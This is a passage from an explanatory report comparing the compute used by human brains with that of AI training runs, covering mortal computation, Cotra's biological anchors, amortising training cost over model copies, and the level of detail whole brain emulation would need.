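The device works if g₁w₁ = 1 and g₂w₂ = −1. Device A has g₁ = 0.8 and g₂ = 1.25, so training settles on w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = −0.8. Device B has g₁ = 1.25 and g₂ = 0.8. With A's settings, B calculates roughly 1.56x₁ − 0.64x₂. If the signals are 1 and 2, the output is about 0.28, which wrongly indicates that the first signal is larger.

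An engineer who measured B's wiring could work out that it needs 0.8 and −1.25, so A's knowledge would survive. Mortality therefore depends partly on how well people can measure a device. Measuring two wires takes minutes, but nobody knows how to measure 10¹⁴ synapses.

Digital chips avoid the problem by driving each transistor clearly on or off, so small differences between transistors don't change the bits. This takes more energy than letting voltages settle at values in between, and manufacturers have to throw away chips that stray too far from the design.

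Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, present this as a trade in which engineers give up copying in exchange for cheaper hardware that uses less energy. They think artificial general intelligence may require this trade. Much of the saving they describe comes from not moving data between processor and memory, which by their figures takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic. But IBM's NorthPole chip avoids most of that data movement even though its weights can be copied, so the factor of 100 doesn't measure how much energy giving up copying saves.

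Ororbia and Friston also broaden the term. They think intelligence grows out of a living thing's effort to keep itself going, so their mortal computer is one that processes information in order to persist. The device with two settings is mortal in Hinton's sense but does nothing to preserve itself, while a program could guard its own power supply and still be easy to copy. Only Hinton's narrower sense matters for how much compute training takes.

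### Kleiner's definition

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to define mortal computation exactly by defining its opposite. He calls the basic operations of an instruction set "reference computations". A computation is immortal if one could order and combine some class of reference computations to produce it, and mortal otherwise. He uses this definition to argue that consciousness, if it is a computation, is a mortal one and cannot be a program.

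Kleiner admits that nobody yet has a constructive definition, one that states what mortal computation is instead of what it isn't. He also finds two ways to read Hinton:

- On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that an outside programmer does not fully know. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry it out.
- On the ontic reading, the device does something that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine's memory changes only when the machine writes to it, for instance, and its next step depends only on its present state. Some physical hardware might break these rules.

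The definition has a serious gap because it lets a computation be its own reference. If the class contains only the computation in question, one can "build" that computation in a single step, so every computation counts as immortal. Kleiner's surrounding text suggests a repair, since he describes the reference as something that a whole class of hardware implements. With that repair, however, a computation that only one device could do would stop being mortal once somebody built a second such device.

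Kleiner's definition also misses the device with two settings. The device subtracts one number from another, which any laptop can do with its basic operations, so the computation is immortal by this definition even though A's settings are useless on B. The definition applies to computations, not to the learned settings Hinton was writing about.

Kleiner's own assumptions also exclude the epistemic reading. He assumes that every immortal computation is a Turing computation, that programmers can write any Turing computation as a program, and that every program is immortal, so the immortal computations are exactly the Turing computations. An ordinary computation would then be immortal even if outsiders didn't know it, which leaves only the ontic reading. Supporting that reading would require evidence that brains do something no Turing machine does, and unmeasured quirks are not evidence of this.

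The epistemic reading is enough for comparing compute. If nobody can read out what a brain has learned and transfer it, the next brain has to learn it again, whether or not a Turing machine could have done the same computation.

### Adding up a lifetime

About 32 years make 10⁹ seconds. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the total is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting only up to age 18 would give 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the FLOP/s estimate. Counting spikes gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over the same 32 years.

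The largest training runs are now well above the central figure. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) quotes New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations for OpenAI's first GPT model and nearly an octillion, or 10²⁷, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, does not yet reflect the higher figure in its list, where the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

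Other leading models took much less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP each, and some far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning after the main training. A reply there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

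The table converts these figures into the time a brain would take to reach the same total at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Training run | FLOP | Brain time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 10 years |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 3,200 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 32,000 years |

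The recent entries are rough estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that companies have published no exact figures for the leading models.

### What the lifetime figure counts

A developer's training figure leaves out the compute later used to run the finished model for its users. The 10²⁴ FLOP for a person covers all the brain's operations in those years, including those behind walking, talking and sleeping, because the same operations that ran the brain also trained it.

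The full 10²⁴ operations are a better counterpart to a training run than the operations that change synapses alone. Counting only those would halve the total if learning doubles the arithmetic, as gradient descent does in Carlsmith's estimate. But an AI model's training figure includes the arithmetic for producing outputs as well as for correcting them, because a network has to produce an output before it can find the errors in it. A child likewise has to try to catch a ball in order to learn to catch one.

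It is therefore a mistake to count the compute for running a person's brain separately from the compute for training it. An AI company uses compute to train a model, and more whenever somebody uses the model. The 10²⁴ operations that trained a 32-year-old's brain also covered years of talking, working and solving problems. Another 32 years would add another 10²⁴, and those operations would go on training the brain too.

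Counting the compute of only one lifetime underestimates what it takes to produce a rare ability. Suppose that for every world champion at the board game Go, 10,000 children spend ten years at full-time Go schools. Their training would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP per champion, about three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. AI developers have failures too, and the figure for a model's final training run normally leaves out abandoned runs and earlier experiments.

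### Evolution as training, or as programming

Newborns start with brains laid out by genes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Some people therefore think evolution is the real counterpart of a training run and a lifetime is more like using the finished model.

Byrnes argues against this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares evolution to programmers, the genome to the code they write for training and running a model, and a lifetime to the training run.

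| | If evolution is the training run | In Byrnes's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Programmers writing the code |
| Genome | The trained model | The code for training and running |
| A lifetime of learning | Use of the model, including what it picks up from its prompt | Training |
| What an adult knows | The contents of the prompt | The trained weights |

Byrnes argues against a particular forecast, in which people create human-level AI by running an automated search that designs a whole learning algorithm, as evolution did. He expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, just as engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of random flying machines. He also thinks that automated search is good at finding things that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in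 photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, have fairly simple principles, but a single trial can take weeks on a supercomputer.

The genomic bottleneck supports Byrnes's position, because a genome too small to list the brain's connections looks more like code than like a trained model. The genome is unusual code, though, in that it also produces some working skills before any training, as Shuvaev and colleagues' "genomic" network did.

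Language models that learn from examples in their prompts fit Byrnes's version less well. He wrote that people had directly invented every learning algorithm in use, with GPT-3 as a partial exception. That exception now looks bigger. Gradient descent, not a programmer, produced the procedure by which a language model learns a new task from a few examples. In that respect a training run does resemble evolution, and what a model learns during a long conversation resembles what an animal learns over a short life.

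Byrnes himself doubts that the two levels separate cleanly in people. When someone thinks about a hard question for ten minutes, what they work out in the first five changes their understanding, and they need that new understanding for the next five. Byrnes thinks a person who stopped learning would be like an amnesiac, unable even to keep up a conversation. That may be too strong, since people with severe amnesia can hold a conversation, probably with the help of short-lived changes in their brains. Still, neither column of the table fits exactly, because both require a point at which training stops and use begins, which a brain doesn't have.

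Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also thinks evolution is a bad analogy for training an AI model. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but almost none of it reaches the next generation through the genes. Gradient descent keeps changing the same weights, so later steps build directly on earlier ones. If we count evolution as a training run, most of its computation went into brains whose knowledge was lost when they died.

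Much of this dispute depends on what a forecaster assumes. The lifetime figure is an estimate of the training needed by someone who already has learning rules as good as those in the genome. The evolution figure is for someone who has to find such rules by blind search. AI developers are in between, because they can reason about their designs but have no guarantee of finding rules as good as the brain's. The lifetime figure therefore assumes a version of Carlsmith's condition about "the right software", in which the software is a way of learning.

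### Cotra's two anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used both figures in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each "anchor" was a biology-based guess at how much computation it would take to train such a system.

The lifetime anchor started from the sum above, 10²⁴ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated how much computation all the nervous systems of our ancestors had done. The typical ancestor was something like a tiny worm, whose nervous system she put at about 10⁴ FLOP/s:

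10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, too much for an average to be meaningful, so Cotra gave each a probability, 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for evolution. She gave most of the remaining probability to estimates that started from a network about as large as a brain and used experience with machine learning to guess how much data it would need. She then estimated when a project could afford each amount of compute, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to around 2040.

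In the best-known attack, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were still useful as rough bounds. This seems a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor, since it would be surprising if engineers needed more computation than a blind process did. But Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, pointed out that even this bound might be too low, because Cotra counted only the animals' nervous systems, and an engineer who repeated evolution would also have to simulate their environment.

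Training runs have since passed the raw lifetime figure. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and could not do most of what a 32-year-old can do. Perhaps its training method got less out of each operation than a brain does, or perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low for the brain. Or perhaps the genome supplies something that PaLM's designers did not. Comparing the totals is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

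Training runs are still far from the evolution figure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, getting from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ would take 20 more years, and the last runs would be 10¹⁴ times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. It is very hard to see where the electricity for such runs would come from.

### Dividing the cost among copies

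Both anchors compare one brain, or one species, with one training run. But a company that has trained a model can copy the weights for almost nothing. If training costs C and people run N copies, then:

training cost per copy = C ÷ N

With C = 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the figure for GPT-6 Astra, the cost per copy falls as follows.

| Copies | Training cost per copy, in FLOP | Brain time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
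|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁷ | 32,000 years |
| 100 | 10²⁵ | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 32 years |
| 1 million | 10²¹ | 12 days |
| 2 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 minutes |

For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the training compute per copy equals that of one human lifetime at 1,000 copies and falls further with more. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the two are equal at 100 copies. The compute per person does not fall as more people are educated. Educating a million people to the age of 32 takes a million times 10²⁴ FLOP, because every brain has to do its own learning.

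The last row of the table uses a published estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist, though the estimate is not specific to this model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, assuming the agents run on cheap models. They would run on many different models, and cheap models probably take less than 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

The break-even point is as uncertain as the estimates behind it. If a human lifetime takes 10²² FLOP, the low end of the range, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP breaks even at 100,000 copies. If a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the high end, the model breaks even at ten. If the training estimate were also 30 times too high, a single copy would have taken less compute to train than a person.

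There is a bias in the comparison too, because the lifetime figure includes running the brain and C ÷ N does not include running the model. Suppose that each copy runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the same 10⁹ seconds, which adds 10²³ FLOP. The two sides are then equal when

10²⁷ ÷ N + 10²³ = 10²⁴

or at about 1,100 copies instead of 1,000. The correction is small here, but it puts a floor under the cost. However many copies there are, each one still needs its own 10²³ FLOP to run.

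Failed experiments matter more. If the developer used ten times as much compute on earlier attempts as on the final run, C and the number of copies needed to break even both rise elevenfold. A popular model would still easily exceed that number.

The calculation cannot show whether the copies are worth as much as the people. A thousand copies of a model all know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, while a thousand people have each learned different things. This difference matters little if one model already covers all the specialities a job needs, but it matters more if the work depends on someone noticing what everybody else has missed.

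### What people can pass on

People avoid some relearning by telling each other things, and Ororbia and Friston mention teaching as one way mortal creatures preserve knowledge. But Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second. Reading out the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 70B at that speed would take about 900 years, while a data-centre link running at 100 gigabits per second can copy them in 11 seconds.

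Copies of a model can also pool what they learn. In a large training run, many groups of GPUs hold the same weights and process different text. At each step, the groups combine the weight changes they have calculated, so every copy learns from all the text. Two people who read different books cannot combine the changes in their synapses this way, and have to share what they learned by talking.

Measuring language in bits per second understates its usefulness, because a speaker can choose what to say. A warning that a certain mushroom is poisonous takes a few seconds, and the listener can learn this without risking death by eating one. The listener needs only enough words to adjust their own synaptic strengths, not a copy of the speaker's. Hinton suggested much the same method for mortal chips, in which a new chip could learn to imitate an old one's outputs and would find its own settings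 for doing so.

The new chip, or the student, still has to do some learning. If a discovery costs D, and each of N students needs S to understand it, then:

cost per student = D ÷ N + S

Suppose the discovery took one researcher 10,000 hours, or 3.6 × 10²² FLOP at the usual rate, and a student can learn it in 20 hours, or 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a million students, each one's share of the discovery is only 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but each still has to study for 20 hours. The total per student is about 500 times less compute than the discovery took, and adding more students can't reduce it much further. For a copied model, the compute needed for study, S, is close to zero.

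Language models depend heavily on this slow channel because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. The 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run does not include the computation in the writers' brains.

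## Why the missing divide may push brain emulation to finer detail

Speech conveys only a small part of what a person knows. Scientists might one day copy the rest by scanning a brain and building a computer model that behaves like it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) calls such a model an emulation if it reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour.

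Anyone building an emulation has to decide how much physical detail to leave out. The divide between hardware and software makes this easy when emulating a computer, but nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Each step towards finer detail can multiply the computing power needed by a thousand or more.

### Emulating a computer from its manual

Many home computers of the 1970s and 1980s used versions of the 6502 processor, and people still run their games on emulators. The 6502 has 56 kinds of instruction and a few registers. An emulator stores the contents of the registers and memory as numbers, reads the game's next instruction, and changes the numbers according to the processor's manual, without calculating any voltages.

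Emulating a chip from its manual usually takes tens of clock ticks on a modern processor per instruction. The transistor-level simulation of the 6502 mentioned earlier takes about a million modern ticks for each tick of the original chip, and each instruction lasts at least two original ticks. Working from the manual therefore reduces the computation by a factor of tens of thousands or more.

The saving is possible because engineers built the chip to allow it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, points out that all that matters about a transistor's voltage in a digital computer is whether it is above or below a threshold. Designers try hard to keep physical disturbances from changing which side of the threshold it is on.

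Emulation gets harder where designers did not provide this protection. The Commodore 64's sound chip contained analogue filters that varied from chip to chip, and programmers had to measure real chips to imitate the filters. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expect that emulating an analogue video effect could require a detailed simulation of the electronics.

Any machine that runs interchangeable software must have a level at which most hardware details stop mattering. A brain doesn't run such software, so it need not have such a level. No engineer chose which of its variables to protect, and no manual describes how it works. A brain could still be easy to predict without modeling every physical detail, as a pocket calculator is even though it has no replaceable program.

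### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulator needs scale separation. This occurs when processes on very different scales of size, energy or time become uncoupled, so that people can predict the large or slow ones without following the small or fast ones. For example, physicists can predict how a laser beam builds up without following individual atoms that produce the light. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies affect large ones.

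The idea can be put in mathematical terms. Let x be the complete physical state of a brain, and let φ(x) be the part that a model keeps, such as which neurons are firing. Physics turns x into a new state, F(x). The model's level is closed if some rule G satisfies

φ(F(x)) = G(φ(x))

for every state x the brain might be in. In other words, if two brains look the same to the model now, they must still look the same a moment later. If they differ because one had more calcium in its synapses, the modeller has to add calcium to the model. Something else may then affect the calcium.

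Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at least one level of detail between atoms and the whole brain is suitable for emulation. It might be the synapse, where a simple description of how its strength changes could replace the chemistry, or a lower level, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could use small columns of cortex as its basic units. They accept that brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists.

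### What each level would cost

The neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a series of levels of detail at the workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. The table shows their FLOP/s estimates for running a human brain in real time. It leaves out the two coarsest levels, which describe the brain as a set of large functional units, and a full quantum simulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom give no estimates for these.

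| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Storage, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
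| Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity as well | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| Protein complexes | The states that groups of proteins are in | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| Distribution of complexes | Where those groups are inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Each FLOP/s figure multiplies the number of things to track by the arithmetic for one update and the number of updates per second. For the metabolome, the calculation is:

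10¹⁶ compartments × 100 substances × 10³ FLOP × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

These are very rough guesses. Carlsmith noticed that the figure in the row for spiking neurons does not match its inputs, since 10¹⁵ synapses, at 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Both the listed figure and 10¹⁹ are above his range for the brain, partly because this model updates every synapse 1,000 times a second whether or not a spike arrives.

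The main obstacle also changes with the level of detail, and it is memory only if fairly simple neuron models are enough. A spiking model would need about 220 of Nvidia's B200 chips for arithmetic, at their 8-bit rating, but about 42,000 to hold the data. A model of the metabolome would need 5 million chips for storage and more than 2 billion for arithmetic.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected emulation to need a level of detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome. By the table's figures, their answers differed by a factor of ten million in compute. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought emulation might at first need to model protein complexes. Carlsmith warns that attendees of a brain emulation workshop are unlikely to be a representative sample.

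Lack of knowledge also pushes modellers towards finer detail. Physicists know the laws that govern a molecule's motion, but nobody can write down what most brain regions compute. A more detailed model therefore requires less insight into the brain's computations than a coarser one, though it needs more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may include more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know which details can be left out.

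### A circuit that its logic diagram cannot explain

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes an electronic device that has no separation at the level where engineers would normally look for one. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a corner of an FPGA (a chip whose circuits people can reconfigure) with 100 logic cells and no clock. Instead of designing the circuit, he had a computer breed it:

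1. The computer generated 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and measured how much the average output differed between the tones.
3. It kept the best configuration and produced 49 new ones by recombining high scorers and flipping a few bits at random.
4. It repeated the process for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

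The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed. Thompson then held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them. In a single chain, these would delay a signal by at most 160 nanoseconds, while the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat. The logic cells were also not behaving as logic. Earlier in the process, Thompson's oscilloscope had shown waveforms that he thought a digital designer would find "utterly absurd".

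Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these cells constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit had also adapted to its surroundings. It worked across the roughly 10°C range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the same configuration into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

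An emulator that worked from the logic diagram would leave out cells that the circuit needs. A faithful one would have to include the electrical delays and capacitances of that corner of the chip, the stray coupling between cells, the supply voltage and the temperature. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would take equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. An emulator at the electrical level might still work, though, because his results give no reason to think that it would have to follow individual atoms.

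### Would evolution produce a separate level?

Brains evolved too, so they might resemble Thompson's evolved circuit more than a designed chip like the 6502. Some people conclude that brains have no level of detail at which emulation is practical. They argue that a useful level has to be simple enough to run on a computer people could build. It also has to be closed, meaning that nothing it leaves out affects what happens next at that level. A list of spikes might be simple enough, but it leaves out chemistry that affects later spikes. A complete list of molecules leaves out very little but is far too large. These people think evolution is unlikely to have produced a level that meets both conditions.

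One reason brains lack a divide between hardware and software is that they don't need one. Computers separate the two so that the same program can run on many machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program.

But to survive, animals need brains that keep working when physical conditions change. A fever can raise the brain's temperature by several degrees, neurons die, and cells continually replace the proteins in their synapses. Thompson hoped to make his circuits more robust by testing each configuration on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Animals have always evolved under varied conditions, which should make their brains insensitive to the details that vary, but not to chemistry that works the same way in every brain.

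Another reason is energy. Digital chips use extra power to keep their signals far above the noise, and natural selection tends to remove waste. A brain that computed directly with its physical processes could use less power.

This applies to the sharp kind of separation that engineers build into chips. A laser, by contrast, is predictable from a few large-scale quantities without anyone spending energy to make it so. Brains also seem to spend energy on some protection against small disturbances. A spike is all-or-nothing, and the axon renews it along the way, so small disturbances to its voltage don't build up. By Lennie's figures, producing spikes and restoring the ions they displace takes about a quarter of the cortex's energy.

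The third reason is that evolution adapts whatever is already there. A new function may use a molecule that has another job, and later functions come to depend on both jobs. This is probably true of brains, and it makes a useful level of detail for emulation harder to find. Whether it also makes emulation impractical depends on how much of the second job a model has to copy.

### A molecule with two jobs

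Cao gives an example in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Neurons run on ATP, a molecule that powers the pumps in their membranes. It would be natural to treat ATP as fuel and leave it out of a model of thinking, just as an emulator leaves out a computer's power supply. But ATP also carries signals:

- Star-shaped brain cells called astrocytes use it to pass on waves of calcium, which affect nearby neurons.
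- Outside the cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness.
- Inside neurons, it is the raw material for cyclic AMP, a messenger that can change a neuron's response to a neurotransmitter in less than a second.

A model that tracked only spikes would therefore leave out something that affects spikes.

In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (December 2025), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue more generally that computation in brains combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, such as spreading chemicals and electric fields. They also argue that the need to save energy shapes all of this computation. They call it "scale-inseparable" because large and small processes continually influence one another. On this view, no one can separate an algorithm in the brain from the physical process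 that carries it out.

The ATP example shows that spikes alone are not a closed level, but it does not show how much has to be added. Suppose a model divided the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide, which Sandberg and Bostrom consider for modelling electric fields. That gives 1.4 × 10¹² cubes. If the model kept one adenosine concentration for each cube and updated it 100 times a second at 100 FLOP per update, the extra arithmetic would be:

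1.4 × 10¹² × 100 × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This is about a billionth of the estimate for the metabolome. The cubes would be too coarse to track cyclic AMP inside a single dendrite, which might require the model that needs more computing power. So when researchers learn that a molecule matters, they can't tell much about the computing power needed until they also find out how finely a model has to track it.

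### From consciousness to performance

Milinkovic and Aru are mainly concerned with consciousness, as are many of the people who argue that evolution would not have separated the brain's levels. Someone can consistently believe that physical details matter to consciousness even if they make no difference to anything a person does. A claim about task performance cannot rely on such details. Carlsmith defines a task only by the relation between inputs and outputs, and he sets consciousness and personal identity aside. To show that matching the brain's performance requires fine detail, the argument needs three premises:

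1. The fine details change the signals that cells send to one another.
2. Performance would suffer if a model left those changes out.
3. No cheaper calculation would do the same job.

The first premise excludes any process that stays inside a cell and never affects its signals. Carlsmith relies on this when he models cells by the signals they receive and send. But a cell that sends few signals could still take a lot of computation to model, because even a short output can be hard to compute. For example, factoring a number of about 800 bits took computers roughly 900 core-years, although the question and the answer both fit in a few lines of text. Carlsmith sees no sign that neurons do anything of the kind.

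ATP satisfies the first premise. The second and third are much harder to establish, and Cao leaves the third open. In Open Philanthropy's notes, she says that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for a set of tasks might not take much computation. But nobody has a principled way to identify those dynamics. Chemical reactions happen in a brain without extra effort, but a modeller who isn't sure which ones matter may have to simulate many that don't. Cao adds that, despite a lot of effort and computing power, scientists had not captured the behaviour of even a single bacterium, *E. coli*, in a computer model.

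### Which details average out

The equation for a closed level requires an exact match, and almost nothing in nature matches exactly. Engineers can calculate the drag on a wing without following every eddy in the air, even though turbulence is a standard example of missing scale separation. An emulation also needs only a level that is nearly closed, with errors too small to affect what its builders want to copy.

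A simple calculation shows which small influences matter. Suppose a neuron receives one spike through each of 1,000 synapses, and each synapse has 5 release sites with a release probability of 0.4. On average, the synapses release 2,000 packets of neurotransmitter. Because release is random, the total typically varies by about 35 packets from one occasion to the next:

√(1,000 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 35

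Now suppose that a chemical the model omits changes the release probability by 0.01. If it raises or lowers the probability at each synapse independently, the changes nearly cancel, typically shifting the total by about 2 packets, much less than the random variation. If it raises the probability at every synapse, the total rises by 50, which is more than the random variation and could change whether the neuron fires.

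An omitted influence can therefore matter a great deal even if it is tiny at each synapse. But an influence that acts on all the synapses together is easy to add to a model, because one number can represent it. An influence that differs randomly between synapses would take many numbers, but it largely cancels out. An influence that differs between synapses in a pattern the brain uses would require fine detail. Anyone who thinks emulation has to include a great deal of chemistry needs to show that many influences are like this. The calculation also assumes that the neuron simply adds up its inputs, but real dendrites can do more complicated things.

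An algorithm can take some of its inputs from processes below the model's level and still be an algorithm. For example, a computer can estimate π by choosing random points in a square with sides of length 1 and finding the fraction that are within a distance of 1 from one corner. Four times that fraction is close to π, and with a million points the error is usually below about 0.003. If the random numbers come from electrical noise, replaying one run exactly would require simulating the noise source down to its electrons. But any other good source of random numbers gives an equally accurate answer.

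Replacing the noise with its average would ruin the method. If every random number were 0.5, every point would be at the centre of the square, and the program would estimate π as 4. The noise must have the right statistics, but its exact sequence doesn't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the same to be true of brains, and suggest that a random-number generator could replace the brain's own noise.

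Noise also limits how much use a brain could make of microscopic detail. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Sandberg wrote in 2013 that random behaviour in ion channels can shift the timing of spikes by milliseconds, and that noise limits how precisely people perceive and move. If a brain's abilities depended on microscopic details, this constant noise would make its behaviour erratic. People are somewhat unpredictable, but they can reliably recognise a friend or finish a sentence.

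This is good evidence that details noise quickly scrambles, such as the paths of individual molecules, don't play an important role. It is weaker evidence against concentrations, because a concentration averages over many molecules and can stay stable for seconds. Noise is therefore a reason to doubt that emulation needs the detail in the bottom rows of the table, but it does little to show whether emulation needs the metabolome or only spiking neurons.

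Chaos in the brain does not make finer detail necessary. In a chaotic system, small differences grow into large ones, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. If the error in a brain model doubled every 50 milliseconds, making the model a thousand times more accurate would delay the divergence by only ten doublings, or half a second. At that rate, no practical level of detail could reproduce a person's exact train of thought for an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom instead require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise and that it behave in a way the original brain might have.

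Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding to them, while others start from the brain's full complexity and want evidence before leaving anything out. Nobody knows enough about how brains work to satisfy either side.

### One person's brain or any person's abilities

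The detail needed also depends on what the builders want to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a typical human brain, which would behave and learn as people in general do, from an emulation of a particular person. The second would have to keep most of that person's memories and skills, and its activity would have to resemble that person's brain activity more than anyone else's. At the workshop, Fiala thought this would take at least a model of spiking neurons, and probably the metabolome or something finer to capture everything that contributes to the computation.

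Copying a particular person requires measurements as well as computing power. An emulation of a typical brain could perhaps start with synapses drawn at random according to general rules and then learn, as a child does. But a particular person's knowledge depends on their actual synapses, which a scan would have to measure. It may also depend on quirks of the surrounding neurons, as in mortal computation. If the scan missed those quirks, the emulation might keep most of the person's abilities but lose some, as Thompson's configuration did when it was moved to another corner of the chip.

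The loss need not be permanent. Thompson's circuits recovered perfect performance in the new corner after 100 more generations. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulated brain might similarly adapt to a standard spinal cord in place of its own, though its simulated body could be practically paralysed for what would feel like months. That period of adjustment would be acceptable to someone who only wants a capable worker, but if the aim is to preserve a person, each adjustment might replace a little of what the scan was supposed to save.

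Other omissions matter less than they may seem to. Most proposed scanning methods record the brain's structure but not its activity, so they would lose ongoing patterns of spikes and short-lived changes in synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulated person to have forgotten the time just before the scan. New neurons form in some parts of the adult brain, but this takes more than a week, so an emulation that only had to run for a few days could probably leave it out.

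Matching human abilities does not require copying a brain. An emulator of Thompson's circuit would need detailed measurements of one corner of one chip. A program that only had to do the circuit's job could measure the time between successive rises in the signal and report the higher tone if that time was shorter than half a millisecond. A very cheap processor with a clock could run it. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for most of what people do, but AI developers, unlike people emulating a brain, are free to look for one. Even if emulating a person takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a program with the same abilities might need far less.

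## Evidence on how much detail a working brain model needs

Researchers can test which details a brain model can leave out by building a model without some of the detail and comparing it with a real cell, circuit or animal. Arguments about noise and evolution cannot settle the question on their own. Researchers have now run such tests at scales from one neuron to the whole nervous system of a fly.

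### Predicting one neuron

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2020), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron. They started with a simulation that follows currents through ion channels along the whole dendritic tree of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex. They sent random spikes to the cell's synapses and trained an artificial network to predict its output from those spikes alone. Carlsmith reports that a network with seven layers of 128 channels accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Its spike predictions scored 0.991, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

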